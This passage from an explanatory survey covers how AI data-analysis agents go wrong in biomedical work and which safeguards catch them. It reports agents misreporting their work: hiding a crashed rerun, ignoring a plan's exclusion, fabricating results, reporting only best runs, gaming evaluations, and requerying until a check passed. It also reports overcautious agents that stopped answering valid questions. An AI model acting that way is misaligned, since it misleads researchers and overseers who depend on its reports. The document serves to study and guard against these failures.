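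In all nine plans that it wrote itself, the agent chose suitable survival methods. The simplest results barely varied, and the median time for an eye to reach 70 letters on the standard eye chart was 2.03 or 2.04 years in the completed runs. Problems arose in the choice of eyes to include and in the Cox model, which estimates how a patient's characteristics affect the rate at which an event occurs.

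The Cox model's result is a hazard ratio. In the reference analysis, the ratio for five extra letters of vision at the start was 1.434. At any given moment, an eye with five more letters was about 43% more likely to reach the 70-letter mark next. The concordance is the share of comparable pairs that the model puts in the right order, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A few of the runs show how differently these figures could go wrong:

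| Run | Eyes included | Hazard ratio per five letters | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference analysis | 5,978 | 1.434 | 0.749 |
| Own plan, Code (all three runs) | 5,794 | about 1.44 | 0.749 |
| Own plan, Cowork, second run | 5,978 | 1.329 | 0.668 |
| Supplied plan, Chat, second run | 5,978 | 1.219 | Not reported |
| Supplied plan, Code, second run | 5,978 | 1.436 | 0.753 |
| Supplied plan, Cowork, second run | 5,809 | 1.261 | 0.867 |

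Seven of the nine runs that followed the agent's own plan left out the same 184 eyes because the script used a strict inequality, such as "less than", where the reference included the boundary value. Losing 3% of the eyes barely changed the hazard ratio, so checking the main result would not have revealed the mistake. Repeating the analysis would not have revealed it either, because all six Chat and Code runs made the same mistake.

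Those Code runs also gave the ratio per letter, 1.075, instead of the customary ratio per five letters. The error is benign because raising 1.075 to the fifth power gives the five-letter ratio, about 1.44, but a clinician who missed the unit might think that starting vision hardly mattered.

When the researchers supplied a detailed plan, the agent's analysis included most of the eyes that had been missing. The plan also told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the Cox formula and explained why. According to the researchers, the agent built the data structure that the plan described but still put the injection count into the formula.

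An eye that takes longer to reach 70 letters has more time to receive injections, so the injection count partly reflects the outcome that the model is meant to explain. In four of the eight completed runs, the hazard ratio for five extra letters fell to between 1.22 and 1.26, which reduced the apparent advantage from 43% to as little as 22%. In the other four, the ratio stayed close to 1.43, so only someone who read the formula would have known that the agent had not followed the plan.

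**The quality of the plan did not predict the quality of the code.** One Chat plan stated that the model should measure vision in steps of five letters, but the script treated vision as a set of categories and crashed. The agent repaired the script, ran it again and summarised the second result without mentioning the crash. The most detailed plan, from Cowork, excluded the injection count, but its script included it. The vaguest plan led to a script that analysed exactly the right number of eyes. Nine plans can show only that a good plan does not guarantee good code, but that is enough to rule out relying on approval of the plan without reading the script.

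In one Cowork run, the agent switched from R to Python and split each eye's follow-up into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows instead of the reference's 35,949. Concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867, so a researcher choosing between versions by concordance would have kept the faulty one.

### From a bad calculation to a wrong conclusion

The same Cowork run also reversed a result, implying that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time. The agent called this paradoxical but still reported it with confidence. In another run, the agent claimed that the drug aflibercept was better at helping eyes reach the 70-letter mark, although the original study had found no such effect.

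A clinician graded 17 written summaries on their interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the published findings. Eight were fully satisfactory, seven had minor problems, and the two just described had errors that could matter to patients. In nearly all runs, the figures in the text matched those in the logs, so checking one against the other would have found few of the errors, which were in the code that produced the logs.

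A researcher with six years of experience in clinical data analysis compared the scripts and outputs with the reference, and one of the original study's authors confirmed the findings. They caught the missing eyes, the forbidden variable, the extra intervals and the undisclosed rerun, partly because they knew that the answer should be 5,978 eyes and 1.434. A team working on new data has no such figures, and the researchers warn that checking the code line by line takes substantial time.

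The review also found weaknesses in the reference. A Cox model assumes that a hazard ratio stays constant over time, and several variables violated that assumption. The original script also treated two eyes from one patient as independent, a smaller version of the mistake of counting cells as if they were patients. The agent reproduced both problems. It mentioned the constant-ratio assumption in only one run and did not test it in any run until the researchers asked for diagnostic checks, which it then carried out in 17 of 18 runs.

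A model tested on published data may have memorized the answer. When the researchers questioned Claude without giving it the files, it could recall the published count of 5,978 eyes and the ratio of 1.43. Its own analyses then produced 5,794 and 1.329, so it was not copying the published results, but it also failed to treat the mismatch with figures it could recall as a warning that something was wrong.

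The study covered one agent and one dataset that had already been cleaned. Messier records would probably lead to more errors, and a newer model might make fewer. The study is therefore better evidence of where to look for errors than of how often they occur.

Agents sometimes keep an invalid calculation out of their reports. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) is named after a five-stage routine for improving industrial processes (define, measure, analyse, improve, control), so it bears on biomedicine only by analogy. At some points in its tasks, the evidence is too flawed for the agent to continue as planned. Experts read the reports from 32 cases in which an agent had gone wrong at such a point, without knowing which agent had written each one. In 17 cases, the agent reported a conclusion that the evidence ruled out or recommended an action it should not have. In the other 15, it left out the invalid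 number or used an alternative that the experts accepted.

After weighting the sample to represent all the runs, the benchmark's developers estimate that reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of these decisions (interval 31% to 61%). Reports also claimed too much in 30% of cases where continuing was legitimate. Not every bad line in a log led to a wrong conclusion, but some of the other conclusions came close to being wrong, which an auditor who read only the conclusions would miss.

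### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a predictive model uses information that it would not have when making a real prediction. Suppose a hospital wants to predict, on the day of admission, which patients will die there, and the training table has a column that records transfers to palliative care. If an agent includes this column, its model will score very well, because a transfer strongly predicts death. But the column is still empty on the day of admission, so the model is useless for making predictions then.

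Leakage can also come from the way an agent divides the data. Suppose 10,000 genes are measured in 40 people, half of them ill, and none of the genes is related to the illness. By chance, about ten genes will differ between the ill and healthy groups with a p-value below 0.001. If the agent selects those genes using all 40 people and only then sets ten people aside as a test group, the genes will seem to predict illness in that group too, because its data helped to select them.

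*LeakBench* (2026) measures how much the first kind of leakage can add to a score. It tests agents that build clinical prediction models and includes a task with synthetic records. One of its measures is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds rare cases without raising too many false alarms. Sound baseline models that used only information from admission scored between 0.25 and 0.33. Two careless baselines scored about 0.45, and the whole increase came from leakage.

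A more common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, would have hidden the difference. It is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the event than to one who does not. All the baselines scored between 0.76 and 0.86 on it, including those that failed the leakage check. The records are synthetic, so the size of the gain will not transfer to a real hospital, but the incentive to keep a leaking column will. An agent that revises its code to raise a score has no reason to remove such a column unless something outside the score penalises it.

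Leakage nearly always makes a model look better than it is, whereas a wrong boundary, as with the missing eyes at Moorfields, is as likely to make a result look worse as better. If an agent tries many versions of an analysis and keeps the one that scores best, it will keep versions with leakage disproportionately often.

### Choosing the best run

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University looked for this kind of problem in Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning projects from the first idea to the finished paper. Neither the projects nor the data were biomedical. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines four pitfalls: choosing favourable test datasets, leakage, misuse of performance measures, and selecting results after seeing them. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, reported finding all four. For example,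 the systems used test data during training and picked easier benchmarks over more representative ones.

Nihar Shah, who worked on the same research, later told a research integrity conference in Vancouver about further misconduct by the agents. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, relaying a report from the journal *Science*, says the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. They also ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. Shah said the violations took "a lot of sleuthing to track down".

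The evidence that these systems report the best outcome is stronger than the evidence that they fabricate results. Reporting the best outcome matches the fourth pitfall in the preprint. Fabrication is not among the four pitfalls the preprint was meant to examine, and the news report gives no count of how often it happened. It is reasonable to conclude that these systems can fabricate results, but the evidence is not enough to estimate how often.

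Selective reporting can mislead even when every reported number is correct. As with the dozen variants of one analysis described earlier, running more tests raises the chance of a false positive. Ten independent tests on data with no effect have a 40% chance of producing at least one at the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

The chance of at least one false positive falls when the tests are related. If ten versions of an analysis on the same patients, each tested at the 5% level, overlap so much that they behave like three independent tests, the chance is about 14%. If all ten amount to the same test, it is 5%. A reader who doesn't know how many versions the agent ran, or how similar they were, can't work out the risk.

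Reporting only the best score overstates a method's accuracy, even when the method has some real value. Suppose a classifier's accuracy varies from run to run around an average of 70%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of ten independent runs will average about 73%. An agent that compares its best run with a competitor's ordinary run will therefore tend to report an improvement of about 3 points even if the two methods are equally accurate.

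*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) suggests that agents often claim improvements of this sort. It examined the records of 119 runs on 12 open-ended research tasks from three existing benchmarks. A program turned each record into a network linking the agent's claims to the experiments it had actually run. Only 16–29% of the claimed improvements were real. This is indirect evidence about an agent that tunes a disease classifier, because the audit did not focus on biomedical research and used a program instead of an expert to check the logs. It is still a good reason to ask for the discarded runs.

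### What auditors can find with the logs

A finished paper does not contain the discarded runs. If a paper reports 84% accuracy, a reviewer sees only that figure. The log might contain nine other runs with accuracies between 76% and 81%, which would show that the paper reported only the best run.

The Carnegie Mellon team tested this by having a language model look for pitfalls that people had already labelled. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a later study of automated auditing, reports that the model was far better at finding the pitfalls when it had the logs and code than when it had the paper alone. As further evidence that papers are a poor basis for an audit, the same study cites a test on scientific manuscripts in which no model found more than 21.1% of the errors serious enough to need a published correction. No model's precision exceeded 6.1%, so even for the most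 precise model, about fifteen of every sixteen alarms were false.

Access to the code helps, but models still miss many problems when they have it. In another test that the study cites, the best models detected 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. The tests used different errors and models, so the gap between 21.1% and 46.7% does not measure the value of seeing the code. Both figures suggest that a model's failure to find a problem is weak evidence that there is none.

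The developers of the two research systems did not dispute the findings. Samuel Schmidgall of Johns Hopkins University, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the findings were worth taking seriously and that such systems already come with disclaimers that people must oversee every stage. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, responding to the findings on AI Scientist v2, said that he and his colleagues do not advocate publishing its output as it is.

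These replies are fair but incomplete, because a disclaimer doesn't give people the means to check the work, and researchers under pressure to publish may not check every step. Shah's team wants the tools to log what they tried, what failed and what they reported, which is close to what an execution trace should contain. It does not ask for a ban. The undisclosed rerun in the eye study shows why such a record matters in clinical work. The second analysis may well have been better, but a reader of the summary would not have known about the first.

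### A result that a hidden test could check

In contrast, a study of preterm birth in *Cell Reports Medicine* (February 2026) found that code written by language models matched or beat the work of expert teams on held-out biomedical data. This is a stronger result than a good score on the data the models used for development, because the comparison did not depend on anyone's opinion of the code.

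A hidden test set separates the person or program that builds a model from the one that grades it. The organisers divide the patients into two groups before the work begins. The builder receives measurements and outcomes for one group but only measurements for the other, and predicts the outcome for each patient in the second group. The organisers then compare these predictions with the withheld outcomes.

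Such a comparison would expose many of the errors described in this section. The noise genes chosen from 40 people would predict no better than chance in new people. A lucky run's accuracy would tend to fall back to the usual level. An inflated concordance like the 0.867 in the eye study would probably drop if someone else prepared the test records and calculated the score. Reviewers could learn that the predictions were poor without finding the faulty line of code. Human teams and language models can also take the same test, which makes the comparison between them fair.

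The arrangement fails if the agent can reach the answers. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes one way to prevent this. One agent develops the model, and the evaluation prompt appears only after it has finished. Only a second agent sees the held-out data. A third reads the logs of both sessions, compares suspicious reasoning with the files in the run, and gives a verdict of clean or compromised. The developers added this audit after a pilot study found four ways agents gamed their evaluations.

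A hidden test can still miss some leakage. If the palliative-care column is filled in for the hidden patients too, the model will score well on them but fail when used on the day of admission. The organisers have to remove such columns from both groups, which requires someone who knows when the hospital records each item. The test also becomes less reliable if a team submits a hundred models and reports the best, because the hidden patients' data have then been used to choose the model.

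An agent's predictions can be scored against hidden answers because each patient's outcome eventually becomes known. The eye study instead estimated how strongly starting vision affects recovery. No patient's record contains the true hazard ratio, so organisers can't hide it and score the agent against it. Someone has to compare the formula in the script with the one in the plan.

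## Controlled tests of automatic safeguards

Comparing every script with its plan by hand is slow, so developers have built safeguards that automate part of the checking. Some review the agent's work using a checklist or a model judge. Others collect evidence that the agent didn't have, for example by sending an extra query to a database. A harness can also block a result that fails a check, whatever the agent concludes about it. Most systems combine several of these safeguards, so showing which ones help requires an experiment that removes or varies one at a time.

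### RADAR: checking each operation as it runs

After auditing DS-STAR's silent errors, Yan and colleagues tested their own system, RADAR, on the same 1,054 tasks. RADAR makes the agent declare each operation in a form that ordinary software can check:

1. Map the files. Before any question arrives, RADAR records what each file contains, where it is, and whether it has inspected all of it or only a part.
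2. Select sources. A language model breaks the question into the pieces of information it needs and picks the files likely to hold them. The agent receives the relevant rows and passages with their locations.
3. Declare an operation. The agent chooses one of eight types, such as loading a table, listing a column's values or running a database query, and names the inputs.
4. Check. Before a database query runs, the harness compares it with what it has recorded about those inputs. If they conflict, it rejects the query and explains why.
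5. Run and record. The harness saves details such as the column names and row count of each result. If merging two tables returns no rows, it examines the values that should have matched and sends the agent a diagnosis.
6. Submit. The harness checks that the answer has the declared type and that any required files exist.

The check in step 4 depends on how much of the data RADAR has read. Suppose an agent filters a country column for "United States". RADAR rejects the filter if it has a complete list of the column's values and the list contains only "USA" and "Canada". If it has read only a preview, it allows the filter because the value might appear further down. RADAR would also reject the audited merge that turned two five-row rankings into 25 rows, because the agent had not stated how to pair the entries. When a query crashes, a model may repair it, but the harness rejects any repair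 that reads from different data sources.

Yan and colleagues also ran RADAR without the evidence from step 2, and again without the checks, diagnoses and internal repairs.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR | RADAR without source evidence | RADAR without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent errors in 1,054 tasks | 405 | 289 | 409 | 377 |
| KramaBench score | 48.4% | 72.3% | 61.6% | 64.6% |
| DA-Code score | 46.4% | 52.9% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
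| DABStep score | 32.9% | 52.4% | 44.2% | 42.2% |

RADAR also failed to deliver a result in fewer tasks than DS-STAR (24 versus 84). Of the results it delivered, 28.1% were silent errors, compared with 41.8% for DS-STAR. Both parts of RADAR contributed, but it made about as many silent errors as DS-STAR when the agent started with only basic information about the files. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the agent the right data before it writes code.

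Errors in merging and reshaping tables fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%. Scope errors, such as analysing the wrong rows, barely fell, from 17.6% to 15.6%. Software can detect a merge that lacks a pairing condition, but it cannot determine from the row counts that the question was about a different group of patients.

On KramaBench's biomedical tasks, RADAR scored 67% and DS-STAR 50%. The published scores are consistent with a set of only nine tasks, so the difference would be about one and a half tasks. RADAR's developers also did the audit, and nobody has yet repeated it independently.

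### Trace integrity: comparing the computation with the request

In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose checking whether an operation fits the request, whereas RADAR checks whether it fits the data. The agent writes an "execution contract", a short structured record of the tables, filters, grouping and calculation it intends to use. Software then compares the contract with the code and checks that the columns exist and that the reported answer follows from the output.

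Suppose a researcher asks how many patients received a diabetes diagnosis in 2024. The contract specifies the diagnosis date, but the code filters on the visit date. The code runs and returns a believable number, but comparing the code with the contract exposes the mismatch. If the agent had misunderstood the request and written the visit date in both places, the comparison would pass. A person would then have to find the mistake by reading the contract, which is much shorter than the script.

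Dutta and Moharir tested the idea on 100 database questions, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to write queries in SQL, the standard database language. They compared each query with the benchmark's reference query. When the model wrote SQL directly, 20 answers were correct, but 11 of those came from queries that failed the check. When it wrote a contract first, 24 answers were correct, and 11 of those also came from queries that failed the check.

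A wrong query can return the right answer by luck. For example, if a query omits the filter that excludes children, the count will still be right as long as the database contains only adults. The query will return the wrong count once a hospital adds its paediatric records.

The share of about half is uncertain, partly because the checker rejects some valid queries that it cannot match to the reference. With so few correct answers, the interval for the contract method runs from 26% to 67%. Overall, queries passed almost as often without a contract (39%) as with one (40%), so writing a contract did little by itself to improve them. New research has no reference query, so the only remaining check is to compare the contract with the code.

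### SilentGuard: withholding a result that fails

An API (application programming interface) lets one program request data from another. Some APIs fail silently, for example by ignoring a filter they do not recognise and returning a normal-looking answer. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research APIs and found at least one silent failure in 11 of them. When a filter was misnamed, ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225.

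To test safeguards against such failures, researchers built a catalogue of 400 invented laboratory samples and asked agents to count those that met two or three conditions, such as tumour samples that had passed quality control. They then injected six faults into the catalogue's API, which made it drop the last condition, ignore one field, treat "and" as "or", ignore "not", cap the total at five, or add one to the count. The API always reported success and repeated the fault on every request. Seven open models each answered 36 questions twice under each fault and twice without any.

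The safeguard, SilentGuard, tests whether counts add up correctly. For example, the tumour samples that passed quality control and those that did not must add up to all the tumour samples. If 90 passed and 30 did not, the API should return 90, 30 and 120 for the three queries. An API that ignores the last condition, quality control, returns 120 each time, and the test fails because the first two counts add up to 240. The harness sends the extra queries itself and repeats the test for each condition. If a count fails twice, the harness removes it from the response. It then accepts a final answer only if the number comes from a query that passed.

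| Safeguard | Wrong answers when the API was faulty | Correct answers when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Checklist in the prompt | 72.3% | 84.1% |
| Agent's own model reviews each request | 73.8% | 80.4% |
| Judge without the extra counts, advice only | 71.7% | 80.7% |
| Judge without the extra counts, harness blocks | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| Judge with the extra counts, advice only | 71.2% | 86.5% |
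| Judge with the extra counts, harness blocks | 6.1% | 81.7% |
| Warning from the check | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning, plus permission to say "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Without the extra counts, even a judge that could block results made almost no difference, because 120 tumour samples is a plausible number. With the extra counts, the judge flagged 82.4% of faulty runs. When its verdict was only advisory, however, agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of flagged runs.

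The warnings had some effect on what the agents reported. The agents' stated confidence averaged 1.00 on fault-free runs and 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Allowing the agents to leave the question unanswered greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. With SilentGuard, that share was at most 4% for every model.

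Hiding the failed number also mattered. In a version that left that number visible but still accepted only checked counts, one model gave wrong answers in 24.8% of runs. Agents often sent new queries until one passed the check, then reported its count even though the query answered a different question.

Newer models also gave wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 89.4% of runs with a fault, but in none with SilentGuard. When Dip and colleagues had three GPT-5.6 models run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but correct answers on fault-free questions fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the agents had become too cautious to be useful. These runs used the internal platform of Genentech, a drug company that all three researchers list as an affiliation, and company policy prevents releasing the logs.

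### What withholding costs

SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. Under the six faults, agents with SilentGuard left 95.8% of questions unanswered, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. How much this matters depends on how often the API is faulty. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of requests met a fault, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of questions and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while agents without it would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. Per 100 questions, that is about 65 right answers and 2 wrong ones with SilentGuard, and 68 right and 22 wrong without it.

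An alternative safeguard that recalculated the count using a different method gave more answers. On six new kinds of fault, however, it returned 102 wrong counts in 216 tasks and marked 49 wrong repairs as verified. SilentGuard released 53 wrong counts in the same test, all from faults that its check could not detect. SilentGuard's 1.7% figure therefore applies only to the kinds of fault it was designed to catch.

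Agents also received slightly wrong documentation for nine real APIs, including NCBI's gene database. With SilentGuard, wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3% and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. A much simpler rule, which rejects any request that uses a parameter not on the API's published list, did equally well on its own. A deterministic tool such as gget virus reduces the problem further because the agent doesn't have to write the API requests itself.

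The injected faults closely resemble retrieval errors, such as the filters that agents misapplied when searching for virus sequences. Similar arithmetic can reveal some errors later in an analysis. At Moorfields, the 5,794 eyes that the script analysed and the 184 it left out add up to the 5,978 in the reference. A harness could require every script to account for all its records in this way. This would not establish whether the exclusions were right, but it would make them visible to readers.

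Most errors of scientific method break no such rule. A test that uses the wrong background list or counts each cell as a separate patient still gives a formally valid p-value. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 425 hypothesis tests on scientific data, gives an example in which a few extreme values make an association look highly significant, while a rank-based test finds no significant association. Both tests run correctly, and no extra query to the database would show which one suits the data.

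*scicode-lint* (2026) describes a tool that searches scientific Python code for patterns associated with data leakage, faulty cross-validation and missing random seeds. Such a tool can provide evidence that rereading the report would not, but only for kinds of mistakes that someone has already described.

### How much a judge's error rates matter

The judge that saw the extra counts flagged 82.4% of runs with a fault and 13.9% of clean ones. If a laboratory used a judge with the same error rates on 100 analyses, 20 of them faulty, and stopped every analysis it flagged, it would stop about 16 of the faulty analyses and 11 of the 80 clean ones.

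| | Stopped | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 16.5 | 3.5 | 20 |
| Sound | 11.1 | 68.9 | 80 |
| All | 27.6 | 72.4 | 100 |

The laboratory accepts about 72 analyses, of which 3 or 4 (about 5%) are wrong, compared with 20% before the check. Because of the check, somebody has to re-examine or rerun 11 sound analyses.

An alarm is less useful when errors are rare. If only 5 of the 100 analyses were faulty, the judge would stop about 17, and 13 of those would be sound. Reviewers may start to dismiss the alarms if three in four are false.

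These error rates come from a judge with strong evidence about a simple count. Judges that have to find scientific errors by reading usually do worse. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested automated reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best reviewer found 27% of the errors. At that rate, it would miss 14 or 15 of the laboratory's 20 faulty analyses. Sometimes the reviewer identified the error in its log but left it out of the final review, much as agents reported counts they had reason to doubt.

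Detection rates vary so widely between systems and types of error that a single rate for "AI review" would mean little. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers. The best system found about 71% of them, while two open models trained to review papers found at most 2.3%. GPT-5.5 found 22% of one type of error and 80% of another when it reviewed without a fixed structure. Neither test used biomedical papers or asked the reviewers to check an agent's code.

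*From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) tested a language model that proposed corrections to a statistical model and explained the biochemistry behind them. The data came from cell-free protein production, the same kind of chemistry as the Ginkgo project. The researchers swapped the names of the measured variables, which led the language model to write explanations for the wrong ones. Two human raters, who did not know about the swap, flagged 80 of 100 explanations as inconsistent with the true variables. Three model judges flagged between 55 and 69.

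### When runs or models agree

Repeating an analysis exposes unstable answers but not a mistake that every run shares, as GPT-5.5's wrong counts in VirBench showed. Suppose an agent's answer is wrong 20% of the time. Half of these errors come from a misleading column label that causes the same mistake in every run, and the other half occur independently in each run. Taking the majority answer from three runs reduces the error rate from 20% to about 13%. Eleven runs reduce it to about 10%, but more runs can't bring it below 10% because the label still causes the shared mistake.

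SilentGuard tested a safeguard that sent every request twice and used the second response. It left 74.4% of answers wrong, about the same as no safeguard, because the second response contained the same mistake. Using a different model would seldom have helped either. Six of the seven models gave wrong answers in 77% to 87% of runs with a fault, because they all read the same wrong number. Different models can also share errors of method, such as using the generic statistical procedures that Shi and colleagues found in biology.

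Unit tests that an agent writes for its own code have the same weakness. If the agent assumes that a 1 in the sex column means men when it means women, its test will contain the same error and the code will pass. The test is independent evidence only if the expected answer comes from another source, such as a statistician's hand calculation for six patients.

### Data with no effect to find

A negative control is a test in which the right answer is that there is no effect. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) used one to test a coding agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, on 11 public datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. They shuffled every column separately, which destroyed any relationship between them. The agent analysed the real data 100 times and the shuffled data 100 times, and each time gave a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The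 researchers also made changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding irrelevant columns or a hint that the answer was yes.

A yes counted as well supported if it passed two checks. The average score on the real data had to be reliably above 50, and the scores on real and shuffled data had to overlap by less than 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. Rewolinski and colleagues report that five of the 11 datasets passed both checks and six did not, although a single run could produce a yes for any of them. In five of the six that failed, the agent's average answer was already no. The overlap check changed the result only for the sixth, a dataset about Californian schools, which had an average score of 55.8 but an overlap of 0.28.

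The agent sometimes reported a strong relationship in the shuffled data. In some of these runs it misinterpreted statistical significance, and in others it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. A supervising agent that read the code and conclusions could barely predict the results of repeated runs. On shuffled data, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.18 with the actual results.

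These datasets cover subjects such as mortgages and football, but the same method works on medical data. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies it to models that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One model scored 0.793 on a dataset of seizure recordings, where guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the model's score averaged 0.502 over 100 shuffles, so the original score depended on the real labels.

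Another analysis separated two forms of dementia with a score of 0.670. When the researchers shuffled the diagnoses, the score averaged 0.517 but varied so much that the original result was not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.099). In each shuffle, they gave all of a participant's recordings the same diagnosis. Shuffling the recordings separately would have treated them as independent, the same mistake as treating cells from one patient as independent.

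Testing an agent on shuffled data cannot reveal every problem. If a laboratory processed all the patients' samples on Monday and all the healthy samples on Tuesday, the real data will show differences caused by the processing day. Shuffling the diagnoses removes those differences between the groups along with any real effect of the disease, so the agent may pass the control and still mistake a laboratory artefact for an effect of the disease.

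*BioStudyBench* (2026) uses another kind of control. Agents answer the same question with and without the data from a biomedical study published after the models' training data ends. If an agent does equally well without the data, its success is weak evidence that its analysis was sound.

### Simulated patients with known causes

To test whether an agent can tell causes from misleading associations, researchers need data in which they know the causes. In *DrugTargetWorld*, Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues (2026) generated 20 artificial biobanks of people with and without heart disease. Each has 54,000 participants and includes health records, heart scans, genetic data and data on 2,941 proteins with anonymous labels. Between two and six proteins cause the disease in 19 of the biobanks, and none do in the other.

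The researchers also planted proteins that only appear to affect the disease. For example, high body weight may raise both a protein's level and the severity of the disease, or the disease may raise the protein. Every biobank contains a protein that makes heart scans look better but increases deaths. An agent loses 30 points if it recommends targeting that protein and predicts that patients will live longer.

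Nine agents analysed the biobanks with three budgets for simulated experiments. Claude Opus 5 scored 40 points out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35. Both found 64% of the true drivers on average, but no agent reliably recognised the misleading proteins, although the instructions listed the types of bias to look for, including confounding and reverse causation.

The scoring shows why finding the true drivers is not enough. An agent can earn up to 30 points for identifying them, calculated as

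30 × recall × precision.

If there are three drivers and an agent names all three plus three other proteins, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5, so it earns 15 points. In a real drug programme, each of the three incorrect proteins could lead to months of wasted laboratory work.

The biobank alone cannot separate some pairs of proteins, for instance when one genetic variant affects both. For such a pair, an agent earns 25 points if it identifies the right protein and has tested it in a simulated experiment, up to 17.5 if it reports that the data cannot settle the question, and nothing for an untested guess. *BioDSA-1K* (2025), a benchmark built from 329 biomedical publications, also includes hypotheses that the supplied data cannot settle. In SilentGuard's experiment, many agents reported a number they had reason to doubt until they were allowed to give none, which suggests why benchmarks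 should reward agents for reporting that the data are insufficient.

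## Containing generated code and protecting data

An agent whose analysis is correct can still do damage, because its code often runs on a computer that also holds patient records, passwords and other people's work. Huang and colleagues warn on Biomni's download page that the April 2025 release runs generated code with full system privileges and can access files, the network and system commands. They recommend a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and resources the code can reach.

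### A correct result with costly side effects

Suppose a hospital has sequenced a tumour sample and a blood sample from each of 60 patients. An agent has to list the mutations that appear only in the tumours, and it returns a correct list.

An agent's script may trim the low-quality ends of the sequences and save the result under the original file names, so nobody can repeat the analysis from the raw data. It may also start all 120 alignments at once and take the memory that other groups' jobs need. Even an idle agent can tie up a shared computer. Charles University's *Biomni Web on Chimera*, a guide for users of its computing cluster, warns that a session keeps holding resources after the user closes the browser.

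The self-debugging loop can leak patient data without any attacker. If the script crashes on the sample sheet, the error message may include the row that caused the crash, with a patient's name and diagnosis. The harness then sends that message to the model to fix the script, and the model may run on another company's servers. Access keys can leak in a similar way. Biomni can read its keys for paid services from a text file in the project folder, and a script that prints its settings during debugging could copy a key into a log that the whole team can read.

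### Layers of a sandbox

A sandbox combines several limits, and each leaves something open:

| Layer | What it prevents at the hospital | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Container (a packaged environment with its own view of the file system) | Changes to the server's software or to other projects' files | Damage to any folder that staff connect to it with write access |
| Read-only source data | Overwriting or deleting the raw sequences | Copying the sequences, or saving wrong results elsewhere |
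| Restricted network access | Sending files to an address outside an approved list | Sending patient data to an approved address, such as the model provider's |
| Limited credentials | Using this project's key to open other hospital records | Misuse of the records that the key does open |
| Time and memory caps | Taking over the shared cluster | Harm done within the caps |
| Pinned packages (a fixed list of software in exact versions) | Installing unknown software or an unexpected update | A fault in an approved version |

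Real deployments use some of these layers. Charles University runs Biomni in a container and makes the shared software and datasets read-only. Biomni has a default time-out of ten minutes, the same limit that Medea sets for each script. In Biomni Lab, Phylo lets the agent create sandboxes with a set number of processor cores and amount of memory. The sandboxes all connect to one network file system so that they can use each other's files. This suits parallel analyses, but code in one sandbox could overwrite the work of another unless other permissions protect the shared files.

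Sandboxes also fail when people set them up wrongly. AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 that misconfigured test environments had let agents reach real outside systems. Before the hospital loads any patient data, it should therefore try to break each limit itself, for example by attempting to overwrite a dummy sequence file.

A sandbox limits the damage that generated code can do, but it doesn't ensure that the results are correct. If the agent swaps the tumour and blood labels, its code stays within the sandbox's limits but returns the wrong mutations.

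A memory limit can lead to a silent error. Suppose the analysis exceeds the memory cap and crashes, and the agent repairs it by keeping only one in five of the sequence fragments, known as reads. Some tumour mutations appear in just 5% of the reads at their position, and the hospital's program reports a mutation only if at least three reads show it. The program's chance of finding such a mutation falls from 88% with 100 reads at that position to 8% with 20. The repaired script stays within the cap but misses nearly all of these mutations. The harness can prevent this by referring memory failures to a person instead of returning them to the agent.

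### Package names that models invent

Python programs depend on packages, bundles of ready-made code that an install command downloads by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes name a package that does not exist, and the installation then usually fails with a visible error. But anyone can register an unused name, so the invented name may already belong to a malicious package. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), an agent that installs such a package could expose the user to data theft, unauthorised network access and damage to connected systems.

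*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how often models invent package names when they write code. Sixteen models generated 576,000 code samples for the study. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names.

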